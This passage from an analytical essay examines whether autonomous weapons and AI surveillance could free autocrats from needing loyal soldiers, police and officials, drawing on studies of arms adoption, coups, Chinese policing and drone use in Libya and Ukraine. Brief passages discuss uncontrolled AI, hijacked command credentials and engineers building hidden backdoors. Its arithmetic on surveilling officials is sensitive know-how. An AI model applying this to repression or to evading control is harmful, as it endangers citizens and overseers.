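| Refusals that stop the operation | 2,001 | 51 |
| Yearly cost of loyalty | $50 million | $1.25 million |

The ruler saves $48.75 million a year, although the machines will cost some or all of that. He could instead keep spending $50 million and give each of the 250 people $200,000, which would make them rich in most countries and give them a lot to lose if he fell. He can also be much choosier, because many rulers could find 250 relatives, people from their home town and men with crimes to hide, but few could fill a police force of 10,000 with them.

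On the other hand, each person now matters 40 times as much. A hostile intelligence service could not bribe 2,001 policemen without somebody noticing, but it might be able to bribe 51 operators undetected. So small a group could also organise a strike more easily. The example understates the ruler's risk because it treats all 250 operators as interchangeable. In practice, a few technicians would probably control the software that everybody else depends on, and two or three of them might be able to ground the whole force.

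A small staff is also a little less predictable. If each person independently has a 15 per cent chance of refusing, about 1,500 of the 10,000 police will refuse, and the number will almost never reach the 2,001 needed to make the operation fail. Among the 250 operators, an average of 37 or 38 will refuse, but the number will reach the 51 needed for failure a little more than 1 per cent of the time. If the chance of refusal is 25 per cent, the police operation will almost certainly fail, but the operators will still succeed about 4 per cent of the time.

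People rarely decide independently, though. A policeman in a square can see whether the men beside him have lowered their shields, and he may know people in the crowd. An operator in a guarded room sees a screen and a supervisor. Remote operation would therefore help a ruler most against refusal that spreads through a line of police facing a large, peaceful crowd, and least against a quiet agreement among specialists. The ruler would also need loyal armed guards for the operators' building, so he would still face the guardianship dilemma on a smaller scale.

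No government is known to have replaced its riot police with autonomous weapons, but Chinese police forces have shifted somewhat towards desk work. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest across China with nearly three million government contracts and found that local police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Agencies that had bought more of it then hired fewer police, and a larger share of their staff worked in skilled desk jobs. This evidence is only about surveillance and hiring, and those agencies still had plenty of officers to send into the street.

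It is uncertain whether such changes save money overall. Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that it remains unclear whether AI has much reduced China's spending on "stability maintenance", or public security. He cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that this spending was 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion.

### How refusal could disappear gradually

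A government could also lose its dependence on soldiers without any ruler planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their people as well as they do largely because they cannot function without them. As AI takes over more of the work, states have less reason to care what people want. In their account, this can happen without a sudden coup or a machine rebellion.

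Kulveit and colleagues apply this to the security apparatus, meaning the police, the intelligence services and the armed forces. These forces restrain a government collectively because they can overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it antagonises them too much or does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits them. They also restrain it through discretion, since a whole service or a single officer can refuse a particular order. For example, a government whose conscripts come from the villages takes a risk if it starves the villages, and even if the army as a whole stays loyal, a lieutenant may refuse to burn a village.

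Automation weakens both restraints. Drones have no relatives in the village, so the government can harm it without alienating its own forces. They also lack the discretion a lieutenant has in carrying out orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could make the security apparatus more powerful as well as more obedient, through more accurate surveillance and autonomous military units. Revolution has historically been people's last resort, but a state that could predict unrest and stop it early might remove that option.

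The two restraints would probably disappear at different speeds. Individuals lose the power to refuse as soon as machines take over their jobs, but the armed forces keep their collective power as long as the people who remain can stop the machines. If drones did 60 per cent of an army's fighting but soldiers still fuelled and armed them, the soldiers could paralyse the whole army, and fewer of them would have to agree to do it. A half-automated force might be more dangerous to its ruler than either an army without automation or a fully automated one.

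Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to continue anyway, because each step has its own justification. States that rely on human soldiers may fall behind their rivals. AI systems work without rest and may cost less than officials. Rulers who value control will also like that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not take bribes or build their own following. Much of this forecast depends on whether the systems can be controlled.

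### Would engineers take the soldiers' place?

One objection to Roff's argument is that a ruler would only replace one group of indispensable people with another, because machines need people to build, repair, update and supply them. This is correct with present technology. No armed force is close to full automation, in which machines would also maintain and replace one another and do the government's paperwork, with only the ruler and perhaps a few aides giving orders.

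It is less clear that the new group would restrain a ruler as much as soldiers do, because a state can depend on many people without any of them refusing to cooperate. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six AI systems from the original idea to daily use, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Russia's Sfera and vans with live facial recognition in Britain. They found that the choices of developers, administrators and users all contributed to authoritarian practices, so many people had some influence over the outcome. But they also found that users often failed to follow the rules for human oversight, which made the oversight useless.

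Unlike soldiers, engineers work far from the victims, and many of them make parts or software that also have harmless uses. Their refusal also takes effect more slowly. When a policeman lowers his weapon, the effect is immediate, but a charged drone can still fly the day after its mechanic resigns. A strike by mechanics could end a campaign of repression that lasted months, but it would probably come too late to prevent a massacre on a single afternoon.

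However, their interests may make them less reliable than loyalist police. Like the competent officers in Paine's model, a good drone engineer could expect the next government to need him, and he could also find work abroad. A ruler could respond by hiring engineers who are implicated in his crimes, but far fewer people can maintain a drone fleet than can use a baton.

Much also depends on how many suppliers a government has. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese companies that produced facial-recognition AI, of which 1,095 had at least one public security contract. The Chinese government could replace almost any of them. A small autocracy that buys its whole fleet from one foreign company is in a much weaker position.

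Rulers also depend on some people who are neither soldiers nor engineers. In Leipzig in 1989, local officials called off the police operation. If machines had replaced the policemen, those officials would still have controlled them. Putting the machines under Berlin's direct control, or giving them a standing order that took effect unless someone cancelled it, would have made more difference.

Full automation would largely answer the objection that a ruler would still depend on engineers and suppliers, because he would no longer need their continuing work. He would still need them to build the system, and anyone who kept access to its commands would be as dangerous to him as a disloyal general. Engineers could also secretly design the system to obey someone else, who could then use it to stage a coup.

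### Can a ruler rely on a machine?

The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) predicts almost the opposite of what Roff does. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, he argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. He says these states are good at threatening people, but nobody can jail an AI agent or frighten it into a confession. They also depend on positive feelings such as loyalty to the party and willingness to make sacrifices, which an AI agent can only simulate.

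Autonomous weapons may be incapable of loyalty, but that does not show that they would be unreliable. A simple drone can attack people whose faces are on a list without being loyal to the regime. Roff's argument depends on weapons that do what the ruler orders, and he doesn't have to pay them because they have no motives.

Veitch's objection has more force for AI agents that plan and act on their own for long periods. A ruler can't fully predict such a system from its past behaviour, and if it does something he did not want, he can't punish it as an example to the others. He could retrain it or switch it off if he noticed the problem in time and still had control. With human guards, he could also turn to rival units. If every drone ran the same software, one fault could affect all of them at once, while 10,000 policemen are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

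Autonomous weapons also obey anyone who holds the right credentials. Veitch points out that even a powerful security service cannot seal a country's borders against hackers. If an impostor orders a human guard to arrest the president, the guard may well ask why or recognise that the voice is wrong, but a drone would carry out the order if the electronic signature was correct. Rulers can reduce this risk with better security, but not by making the weapons more capable.

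This objection would therefore still hold under full automation, and might become stronger. With today's weapons, a ruler whose drones misbehave can fall back on human forces, but he could not do so if he had dismissed them. Automation would free a ruler from armed supporters only if he could control AI systems that may be more capable than his officials.

### Does repression make the machines blind?

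To stop opposition before it starts, a ruler must know who his opponents are, but repression makes people hide what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Eddie Yang extended it to AI as the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a 2023 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*. An AI system learns to recognise dissent from examples, so it gets worse at this when people censor themselves and leave few examples to learn from.

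Yang tested this on Chinese censorship. He scored 10 million posts from the social media site Weibo with a real model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content, which let him approximate how Chinese censors train their own systems (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*). Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially in political crises. In a crisis, when a ruler would most need the AI, people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves, so the AI was not trained on them.

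More data of the same kind barely helped, but training the system on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, did help. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang (2023) argues that autocracies have an advantage over democracies here because they can collect valuable data from abroad. Foreign data is only a partial remedy, though. Law points out that people in China use puns and coded phrases that may not appear on foreign sites, and that human censors still make the final decision on ambiguous posts. In 2022, protesters against China's covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect.

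In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe a further problem, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The government can ignore most of the alerts and miss real opponents, or it can pursue every alert, waste its resources and make thousands of new enemies. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI will not remove the dilemma, because real opponents are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials falsify the data to please their superiors.

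The arithmetic is correct for a 99 per cent accurate system, but a system that wrongly flagged only one person in a million would produce about one false alarm in the same population. No system is likely to predict intentions that well, since some people do not decide to protest until the day of the protest. AI could still reduce the problem by rechecking each alert, which now requires many human analysts.

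The results would be very different for the ruler's own elite. Suppose the same system watches 500 senior officials, ten of whom are plotting. It would flag the ten plotters and about five innocent officials, which would be very useful to a ruler willing to arrest all of them. Predictive surveillance may therefore work better on a small group of known people than on a whole population, which supports Roff's suggestion that rulers could intimidate their coalitions. However, senior officials are also best placed to tamper with the data.

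Yang's dilemma depends partly on the technology he studied. A system that learns only from posts that censors have already labelled will miss a new pun. A more general language model, trained on a much wider range of texts, might work out the meaning from context, though it would have more trouble if the government had also censored the model. The political scientist Molly Roberts raises this possibility in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* She also suggests that automated surveillance could free governments from relying on human informants with their own motives.

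There is also some direct evidence that surveillance works despite poor information. Beraja and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest by studying weather conditions that make protest more likely for reasons unrelated to the police. These conditions raised unrest less in places where the police had already bought more of the technology. Facial recognition identifies people who have turned up, without needing to infer their beliefs, so Yang's problem affects it less. However, Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

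Even a ruler who completely misjudges public opinion can stay in power if he has enough force. Iran had installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but millions of people still joined the protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. They rightly cite this as a failure of technological control, but it also shows that the regime's survival depended on people who were willing to shoot, some of them brought in from abroad. Autonomous weapons would do the shooting instead, without requiring any information about what people in the crowd believed.

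His opponents' ignorance can also protect a ruler. In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) model a regime so repressive that neither the dictator nor the opposition can tell how popular he is. Potential rebels who don't know how many others share their views may stay at home. Full automation would weaken the dilemma but not end it, because people would still hide their thoughts from machines. But the dilemma limits a ruler's ability to prevent unrest far more than his ability to crush it.

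### Who would pay for the state and run it?

A ruler with a perfectly obedient army still needs money, food, electricity and people to run the ministries. Soldiers can force a crowd out of a square, but forcing people to run a power station well is much harder. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even ordinary taxation depends heavily on voluntary compliance. Teachers, dock workers and accountants therefore have some influence even over a government that has no reason to fear its soldiers, because a general strike would still hurt it.

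How much influence citizens have over a ruler depends on where the state's money comes from. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future automated economy to today's rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and need less from their citizens. Rulers of these states do not have to bargain with taxpayers, but they still use the money to keep the loyalty of social elites and the military. An oil-rich ruler with a reliable drone force would come closer to needing neither taxpayers nor soldiers, and would not have to wait for AI to take over the rest of the economy.

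For most countries, the objection is strong at present. A government that terrorised its engineers, doctors and farmers would soon be poorer and have less to spend on weapons. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to change if AI systems eventually produce much of the economy's output and taxes on their profits fund the state. The same systems could take over administration, leaving officials unable to delay or soften policies. Under full automation, a ruler would no longer need human taxpayers or administrators. Until then, a ruler with autonomous weapons would have less need to share his revenue with the army but would still need people to collect it.

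## Do better weapons keep autocrats in power, and which governments seek armed drones?

Nobody can yet measure how autonomous weapons would affect a ruler's survival, but researchers have measured the effect of earlier weapons that also let a few armed people do what once took many. Autocracies that had machine guns, tanks and combat helicopters were less likely to become democracies. These weapons still needed crews, and the evidence that they protected rulers from their own officers is mixed.

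### Two centuries of weapons

In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), two University of Copenhagen researchers, the political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender, recorded when every independent country adopted each of 29 weapons technologies between 1820 and 2010, and compared this with when autocracies became democracies. The university's article about the study, *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023), begins by contrasting weapons from two periods. In the early nineteenth century, a skilled soldier could fire a flintlock musket two or three times a minute and might hit somebody 75 metres away. During the Arab Spring, the Syrian government used combat helicopters against protesters.

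Hariri and Wingender explain how they score countries in a later paper, *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (2025). A country gets one point for each technology it uses or has replaced with something better of the same type. A country with automatic machine guns therefore also gets the point for hand-cranked ones. The score ignores quantity, so a country with two jet fighters gets the same point as one with 200. They defend this by arguing that armies standardise quickly. Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and had made two million within five years, enough for all its soldiers.

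According to the University of Copenhagen, an autocracy with the most advanced arms is about 1.3 percentage points less likely to democratise in any given year than one with the least advanced. Among a hundred autocracies of each kind, about one fewer of the well-armed ones would democratise each year, and at most about 12 fewer over ten years. (Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* gives a ten-year difference of 14 percentage points, more than the yearly figure can add up to.) The estimate compares the two extremes, so a single purchase, such as a country's first combat helicopters, would make a much smaller difference.

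The effect is clearest when people are already protesting. In the 2025 paper, Hariri and Wingender used an updated version of Chenoweth and Stephan's list of resistance campaigns, and split the world's autocracies each year into a better-armed and a worse-armed half, adjusting for income. In the worse-armed half, the start of a resistance movement made democratisation 15 percentage points more likely a year later. In the better-armed half, the increase was small and statistically insignificant after one year, and roughly zero after that.

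This is an average, and some well-armed autocracies fell anyway. East Germany had tanks and jet fighters in 1989, but its leadership could not use them because officials would not order an attack. Since 1816, worse-armed autocracies have democratised twice as often as better-armed ones, but most of the difference arose before the Second World War and after 1989. During the Cold War, superpower backing and other influences on a regime's survival may have mattered more than its weapons.

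### Did the weapons cause the difference?

A dictator who is secure for some other reason, such as oil money, can also afford more weapons. His country would then have advanced arms and no democracy even if the arms did nothing to keep him in power.

Hariri and Wingender used geography to deal with this. Countries tend to get a new weapon sooner if countries near them already have it, so they predicted each country's arms from what other countries had adopted, giving nearby countries more weight. They then tested whether the predicted arms were associated with fewer democratisations. A dictator does not choose what his neighbours buy, so his strength should not affect the prediction.

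This works only if the neighbours' weapons influence his country's politics solely through the weapons he acquires himself. But well-armed neighbours could also drag the country into a war, or be richer and trade with it more. Hariri and Wingender checked whether their prediction was linked to income, trade, wars or lesser military disputes, and reported no links.

Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis using the original data and code. The main results held when they gave recent technologies more weight, and when they left out any one country, decade or region. The analysis did less well on the check for other links. Sen and colleagues shuffled the predicted values 1,000 times, and the shuffled values produced a link as strong as the real one once for income, 21 times for wars, and never for trade or military disputes. Neighbours' weapons may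 therefore be connected with a country's politics in ways that don't involve its own arsenal.

Sen and colleagues warn that their test was limited because their computers were too slow to rebuild the prediction from scratch each time. Shuffling may also have exaggerated the problem. It destroys trends, such as the growth of weapons, incomes and trade over two centuries, and so makes ordinary links look rarer than they are. It is fairly well established that better-armed autocracies democratise less often, but it is less certain how much of the 1.3 points is due to the weapons themselves.

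### Did better weapons also prevent coups?

Hariri and Wingender found that advanced arms made every kind of regime change less likely except military coups. On this evidence, better weapons did not solve the guardianship dilemma. Hariri and Wingender suggest that two effects may cancel out, since better weapons make an army more able to take power but may also make its officers more content. The political scientist Samuel Huntington once advised new democracies to give their armies "toys" to keep officers content.

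Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, found a result more favourable to rulers. They measured mechanisation as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers in each army between 1979 and 2019. Only 155 of their 6,153 country-years (one country in one year) had any coup attempts. In their model, the yearly chance of an attempt fell from 3.5 per cent at a low level of mechanisation to 1.8 per cent at the 75th percentile.

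The two studies may disagree because they measure different things. Hariri and Wingender count the kinds of weapon a country has, so a state with one modern tank battalion and a huge infantry can score well. Choulis and colleagues measure how far machines outnumber or replace people within the army, which is closer to the change autonomous weapons would bring. However, a ruler may give more tanks to an army he already trusts, which would produce the same pattern. Choulis and colleagues partly address this concern by citing evidence that armies mechanised mainly because of foreign threats, recent wars and imitation of other armies.

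Their explanation for the result is discouraging for a ruler with drones. The link remained when they held military spending constant, so they doubt that contented officers are the main reason. Instead, they argue that officers fear a battle between tank units of the same army, which would kill many of their comrades. Tanks are also easy to see and block, and armies usually keep them outside the capital. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, many tanks never left their bases because civilians stood at the gates.

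Autonomous weapons would weaken these deterrents. A battle between two drone units need not kill any fellow soldiers, and a crowd at a gate cannot stop a drone from taking off. An officer who commanded drones might therefore fear a civil war less than a tank commander would, and be more willing to attempt a coup.

Choulis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found mechanised armies did worse against insurgents and fought longer civil wars. A plausible reason is that crews inside vehicles talk to fewer villagers and so learn less about who the rebels are. A force of drones would have the same weakness unless its surveillance made up for it.

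### From fewer soldiers to none

The 1.3-point estimate does not include drones. The 2023 study's data ended in 2010 and covered six categories of weapon, from small arms to combat helicopters. Hariri and Wingender did not add armed drones until the 2025 version. The journal version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 technologies in eight categories, including ballistic missiles.

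More importantly, every weapon in the estimate needed somebody willing to fire it. Wingender tells Scientia that modern arms let autocrats manage with "fewer loyal men". That supports the more modest argument about autonomous weapons, in which a few well-paid operators replace thousands of police, but it can't show what would happen if autocrats needed no loyal men at all. The result on coups is a reason not to extend the trend that far, because it suggests that the people who remained kept their power over the ruler even as their weapons improved.

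In 2010, the poorest countries had lower incomes per head than the richest had in 1820, but they had adopted as many weapons technologies as the rich countries had in the 1960s. Hariri and Wingender call this mismatch a "coercive imbalance" in *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, on The Journal of Politics blog. A poor country can buy a weapon long before it could invent or build it, but an educated middle class that demands political rights takes generations to grow. If autonomous weapons spread in the same way, insecure rulers in poor countries would not have to wait for their countries to develop AI industries.

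Cheap weapons could instead help an autocrat's opponents. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, quotes George Orwell's view that expensive weapons favour despots, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. Tanks and jets fit the first part of that view. Small drones are cheap enough for rebels to buy as well, so how much they help a ruler may depend on what remains expensive, such as jamming equipment, surveillance networks and factories that can replace heavy losses.

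### When rulers needed many soldiers

Aristotle associated cavalry with oligarchy, and galleys, which needed large numbers of rowers, with radical democracy. Modern social scientists have made similar arguments about mass armies. A ruler who needs a million soldiers has to offer their families something in return, and he can withdraw it once he no longer needs the soldiers.

According to an abstract by Alesina, Reich and Riboni in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), states began to replace mercenaries with conscripts in the late eighteenth century. To persuade people to fight, elites provided public services, took less for themselves and encouraged a shared national identity. In *War and endogenous democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) observe that many countries gave more people the vote during or soon after major wars. They argue that conscripts fight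 well only if they have an economic reason to make an effort. The vote is a particularly credible reward because a government could break a promise of lower taxes once the war was over.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They concluded that railways made it possible to move and supply mass armies in the nineteenth century, and that weapons able to strike precisely from a distance made such armies less desirable in the late twentieth. Hariri and Wingender similarly report that states with better arms have fewer soldiers for the same military budget.

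Hariri and Wingender argue that Western European rulers had to fight with muskets and then rifles, which required large armies, tax collectors and eventually concessions to taxpayers and conscripts. Rulers elsewhere could often buy tanks and aircraft before they had to make the same concessions. Using data from 1850 to 2010, Hariri and Wingender find that countries whose weapons were more advanced relative to their economies had less democracy, more violent repression and more corrupt officials. These countries also invested less in censuses and other statistics, perhaps because their rulers had less need to know whom they could tax or conscript.

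The evidence supports only part of the theory that conscription won people rights. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) compared the histories of conscription and democracy across the world since the Napoleonic Wars. Conscription made countries more likely to give more men the vote, but only in wartime. The study found no link with other democratic reforms, and no sign that conscription protected democracies from coups. These results fit the explanation that governments were rewarding men for risking their lives, but they do not suggest that a large army makes a country more democratic in general.

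A large army can also have the opposite effect and help keep an autocrat in power. Hariri and Wingender cite work by Albertus and Menaldo, which found that autocracies with more soldiers per inhabitant were less likely to become democracies. The two findings are compatible because a government fighting a war for its survival needs its conscripts' cooperation, while an autocrat at peace can use a large army to police the population.

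Mass armies also explain how people gain political rights better than they explain how people lose them. The United States and much of Western Europe ended conscription without taking the vote away from anyone. Courts, parties and elections can preserve a right after the original reason for granting it has gone. Automation would probably have the greatest effect in countries where people have not yet won such rights. A dictator who could fight a long war with drones would not need to conscript villagers or grant them rights in return.

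### Do autocracies and democracies want machines for different reasons?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how military technology spreads, thinks better weapons keep autocrats in power. In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), published on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS, he warns that a debate confined to rich democracies such as the United States may miss important trends. He argues that automation appeals to autocrats because they distrust their own people, including their soldiers, while democracies want it to keep their soldiers alive.

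Whether poor autocracies could act on this motive depends on where the technology comes from. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) compares AI to electricity, which has many uses, and contrasts it with single-purpose inventions such as missiles. If armies can adapt commercial AI, it will probably spread quickly. If the most useful military systems require secret research or enormous computing power, the richest states will keep them to themselves for longer.

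The best available test of his argument is about armed drones, nearly all of which are remotely piloted. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data on which countries acquired drones. They found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. They suggested that democracies and autocracies each had their own incentives.

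This fits Horowitz's argument but only weakly confirms it. He helped write both the argument and the test, and may have developed the argument after seeing the pattern in the data. Regime type is also only a rough measure of how much a ruler distrusts his soldiers, and remotely piloted drones are an imperfect stand-in for autonomous weapons because their crews can refuse orders.

The result counts against the claim that insecurity drives demand. In the models of Choulis and colleagues, mixed regimes were at least as likely to face a coup attempt as full autocracies, while the odds in democracies were about half as high. If fear of a coup were the main reason for wanting armed drones, mixed regimes should have been among the keenest to develop them and democracies among the least keen, but Fuhrmann and Horowitz found a different pattern.

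Part of the claim could still be true. Mixed regimes may want drones but lack the engineers to make them, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that technical capacity strongly predicts which countries obtain the most sophisticated ones. Insecurity could also explain differences among autocracies, even if it does not explain the difference between autocracies and other governments. But on this evidence, insecurity alone does not make a ruler especially likely to have armed drones.

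Some kinds of insecurity do seem to matter. Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones. Hariri and Wingender found a similar pattern in how quickly countries adopted older weapons when these were new. The table shows how many years sooner adoption came with each factor.

| Factor | Considered alone | Considered with the other four | All five, comparing each country with itself |
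|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the invention | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A neighbour adopted the weapon within ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median population, industry and military resources | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Above-median income per head | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |

In the last column, only war and a neighbour's purchase had a statistically significant effect. Wealth and resources still matter, but they change too slowly within a country to show up there. Democracy made no significant difference once Hariri and Wingender accounted for the other four factors. They conclude that in the short run, states adopt new weapons mostly because of war or a better-armed neighbour.

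None of the five factors measures a ruler's fear of his own army or people, so the table cannot rule it out as a motive. The analysis also leaves out armed drones, which are still spreading. It does show that a neighbour's recent purchase of advanced weapons is enough to explain why an autocrat buys them, though he can still use them at home.

### Are personalist rulers keener on drones?

If distrust creates demand for machines, that demand should be greatest among *personalist rulers*, autocrats whose power rests on personal ties and who face little restraint from a party, army or other institution. These rulers behave as though they distrust their armies. *Authoritarian regimes and civil–military relations* (Escribà-Folch, Böhmelt and Pilster, 2020) analysed autocracies since the 1960s and found that personalist rulers were more inclined than other autocrats to counterbalance, that is,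 to split armed power among rival forces. The paper attributes this to weak institutions, a narrow base of support and the lack of a unifying ideology.

A drone unit would suit this strategy. A ruler could place it under his son or the head of his presidential guard, and the regular army would have to consider it before attempting a coup. It would also need fewer trusted people than a second army. But a state with weak institutions would struggle to provide the reliable maintenance, trained operators and secure communications that the unit needs.

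The little evidence available does not show that personalist rulers have more armed drones. *An Analysis on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)*, a master's thesis (Büyüksavaş, 2021), compared the trade in armed drones across types of autocracy and found no statistically significant difference. It did find some evidence of a link between the trade and how democratic a country was. Büyüksavaş had expected accountable leaders to acquire more drones because voters would blame them for soldiers' deaths. This reasoning resembles Horowitz's explanation for democracies.

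The thesis cannot settle the question because its data come from a United Nations register to which governments voluntarily report their arms imports and exports. A ruler who wanted drones to protect him from his own army would have good reason not to report them. The numbers that buyers and sellers report do not always match, and the register leaves out drones that a country makes for itself.

### How Turkey's drones helped its government

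Turkey has invested heavily in armed drones, and its government had obvious reasons to worry about its army after the attempted coup of 2016. *Unusual middle power activism and regime survival* (2023) argues that drones have helped the government to survive, but for reasons other than protection against the army.

Turkey's drones could build support for its government in three ways. First, Turkey makes, exports and uses its own drones, and their success has encouraged pride and a nationalism centred on technology. Second, the drones have strengthened border security and given Turkey more influence in its region. Third, home-made weapons support the government's claim to be defending the country's interests and self-sufficiency against stronger powers. All three would influence both voters and soldiers, even if the drones replaced no one.

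Drones can also help keep a government in power by making it more popular. This is closer to ordinary politics than to the scenario of a ruler who no longer needs supporters, because the government still depends on being popular. But a drone industry built for prestige and war would also be available to a later government that was more afraid of its own people.

### Would automation help the Chinese party control its army?

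China's army belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and the party places political commissars alongside military commanders to maintain its control. The party's leaders also know that a general can refuse orders, as Xu Qinxian did in 1989 when he was told to lead his troops into Beijing. If Horowitz's argument is right, they should find automation attractive.

They could also see it as a threat. The party controls its army largely by controlling people, through promotions, political education and officers who report on one another. A commissar can find out whether a colonel has been complaining about the leadership, but probably cannot tell whether an engineer has altered the program that chooses a drone's targets. Automation would therefore move power from officers, whom the party has spent decades learning to supervise, to technical specialists, whom it may understand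 less well.

Public evidence does not show which of these considerations matters more to the leadership. China's stated preference for keeping weapons under human control is consistent with either. The example of local police agencies that hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition is also of little help, because those agencies do not command an army that could overthrow the party.

How China organises its autonomous forces might reveal more about what its leaders fear. If they mainly wanted protection from their own generals, they would have reason to put their most autonomous weapons under a separate command that answered directly to the top of the party. If they mainly feared losing control of the machines, they would more likely keep the weapons in ordinary units and require commissars or other party officials to approve their use.

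## What have armed drones done in struggles for power inside countries?

Armed drones helped the governments of Libya, Ethiopia and Sudan stay in power during civil wars, and since 2025 Haiti's prime minister has used them against gangs that control much of his capital. People piloted almost all of these drones, and the governments still needed soldiers or police to take and hold ground. Their opponents have learned to use drones too. In Myanmar, rebels with modified shop-bought drones helped drive a military government out of large areas.

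### Libya: a rescued government and a disputed quadcopter

In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, whose forces held eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. By the end of the year neither side could advance. Haftar had jets, attack helicopters and Wing Loong II drones. The government had Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, remotely piloted drones that carry guided weapons, but Haftar's forces could hit them at their airports or shoot them down with air defence systems from the United Arab Emirates.

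Turkey then intervened for the government. According to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), it sent frigates, anti-aircraft missiles, jammers, howitzers and military advisers, which protected the TB2s and let them hunt Haftar's troops. By early June 2020 government forces had pushed him away from Tripoli, and the panel called Turkey's technology a decisive element in his defeat in western Libya. But Russian-made combat aircraft had arrived in May, and government forces got no further than the centre of the country. The government survived, but the war settled into another stand-off and it did not win the east.

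The campaign is best known for a much smaller machine, the Turkish Kargu-2, a quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself with machine vision. The panel wrote that remotely piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons needed no data link to an operator to attack. In 2021 some publications took this to mean that robots might have killed people without human control for the first time.

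The panel did not state outright that an autonomous drone had killed anyone, as James Vincent of The Verge points out in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for law students. Zak Kallenborn, an American drone specialist, thought the wording "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical, and noted that long-range missiles and howitzers had also been used, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon. Kallenborn conceded in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that only the drone's ability to attack autonomously was certain.

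The evidence behind the claim is thin. The panel's sources for this part of its report are confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, its own analysis, two published studies and social media commentary, and it does not link any of them to a particular Kargu-2 attack. Turkey rejected the claim. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish procurement chief İsmail Demir insists that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. The EurAsian Times quotes Guleryuz of STM, which makes the drone, as saying that the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. Both men had an interest in denying the story, but Guleryuz still conceded a good deal, because a weapon that can distinguish people from vehicles already has much of what it needs to choose between them as targets.

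Better access to the battlefield might not have shown whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously because, as Kallenborn points out, it looks exactly the same under manual control. The panel also lists an Israeli Harpy among the arms that reached the government's side, so the Kargu-2 would not have been the first autonomous weapon in the war. But it would have had a new kind of target. A Harpy looks for radar signals, which people don't emit, whereas a drone that recognises shapes can mistake a child for a soldier.

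The dispute hardly matters to the question of who ruled Tripoli, because the TB2s, jammers, artillery and advisers would probably have been enough to decide that without any autonomous attacks.

### Zaporizhzhia: what was the "first"?

Six years later a war between two states produced much better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report (Kramer, 2026), gives the views of Ukrainian officers and drone experts on how the weapon worked. They think its operators programmed it to fly to that petrol station, where its software picked out the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to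 recognise.

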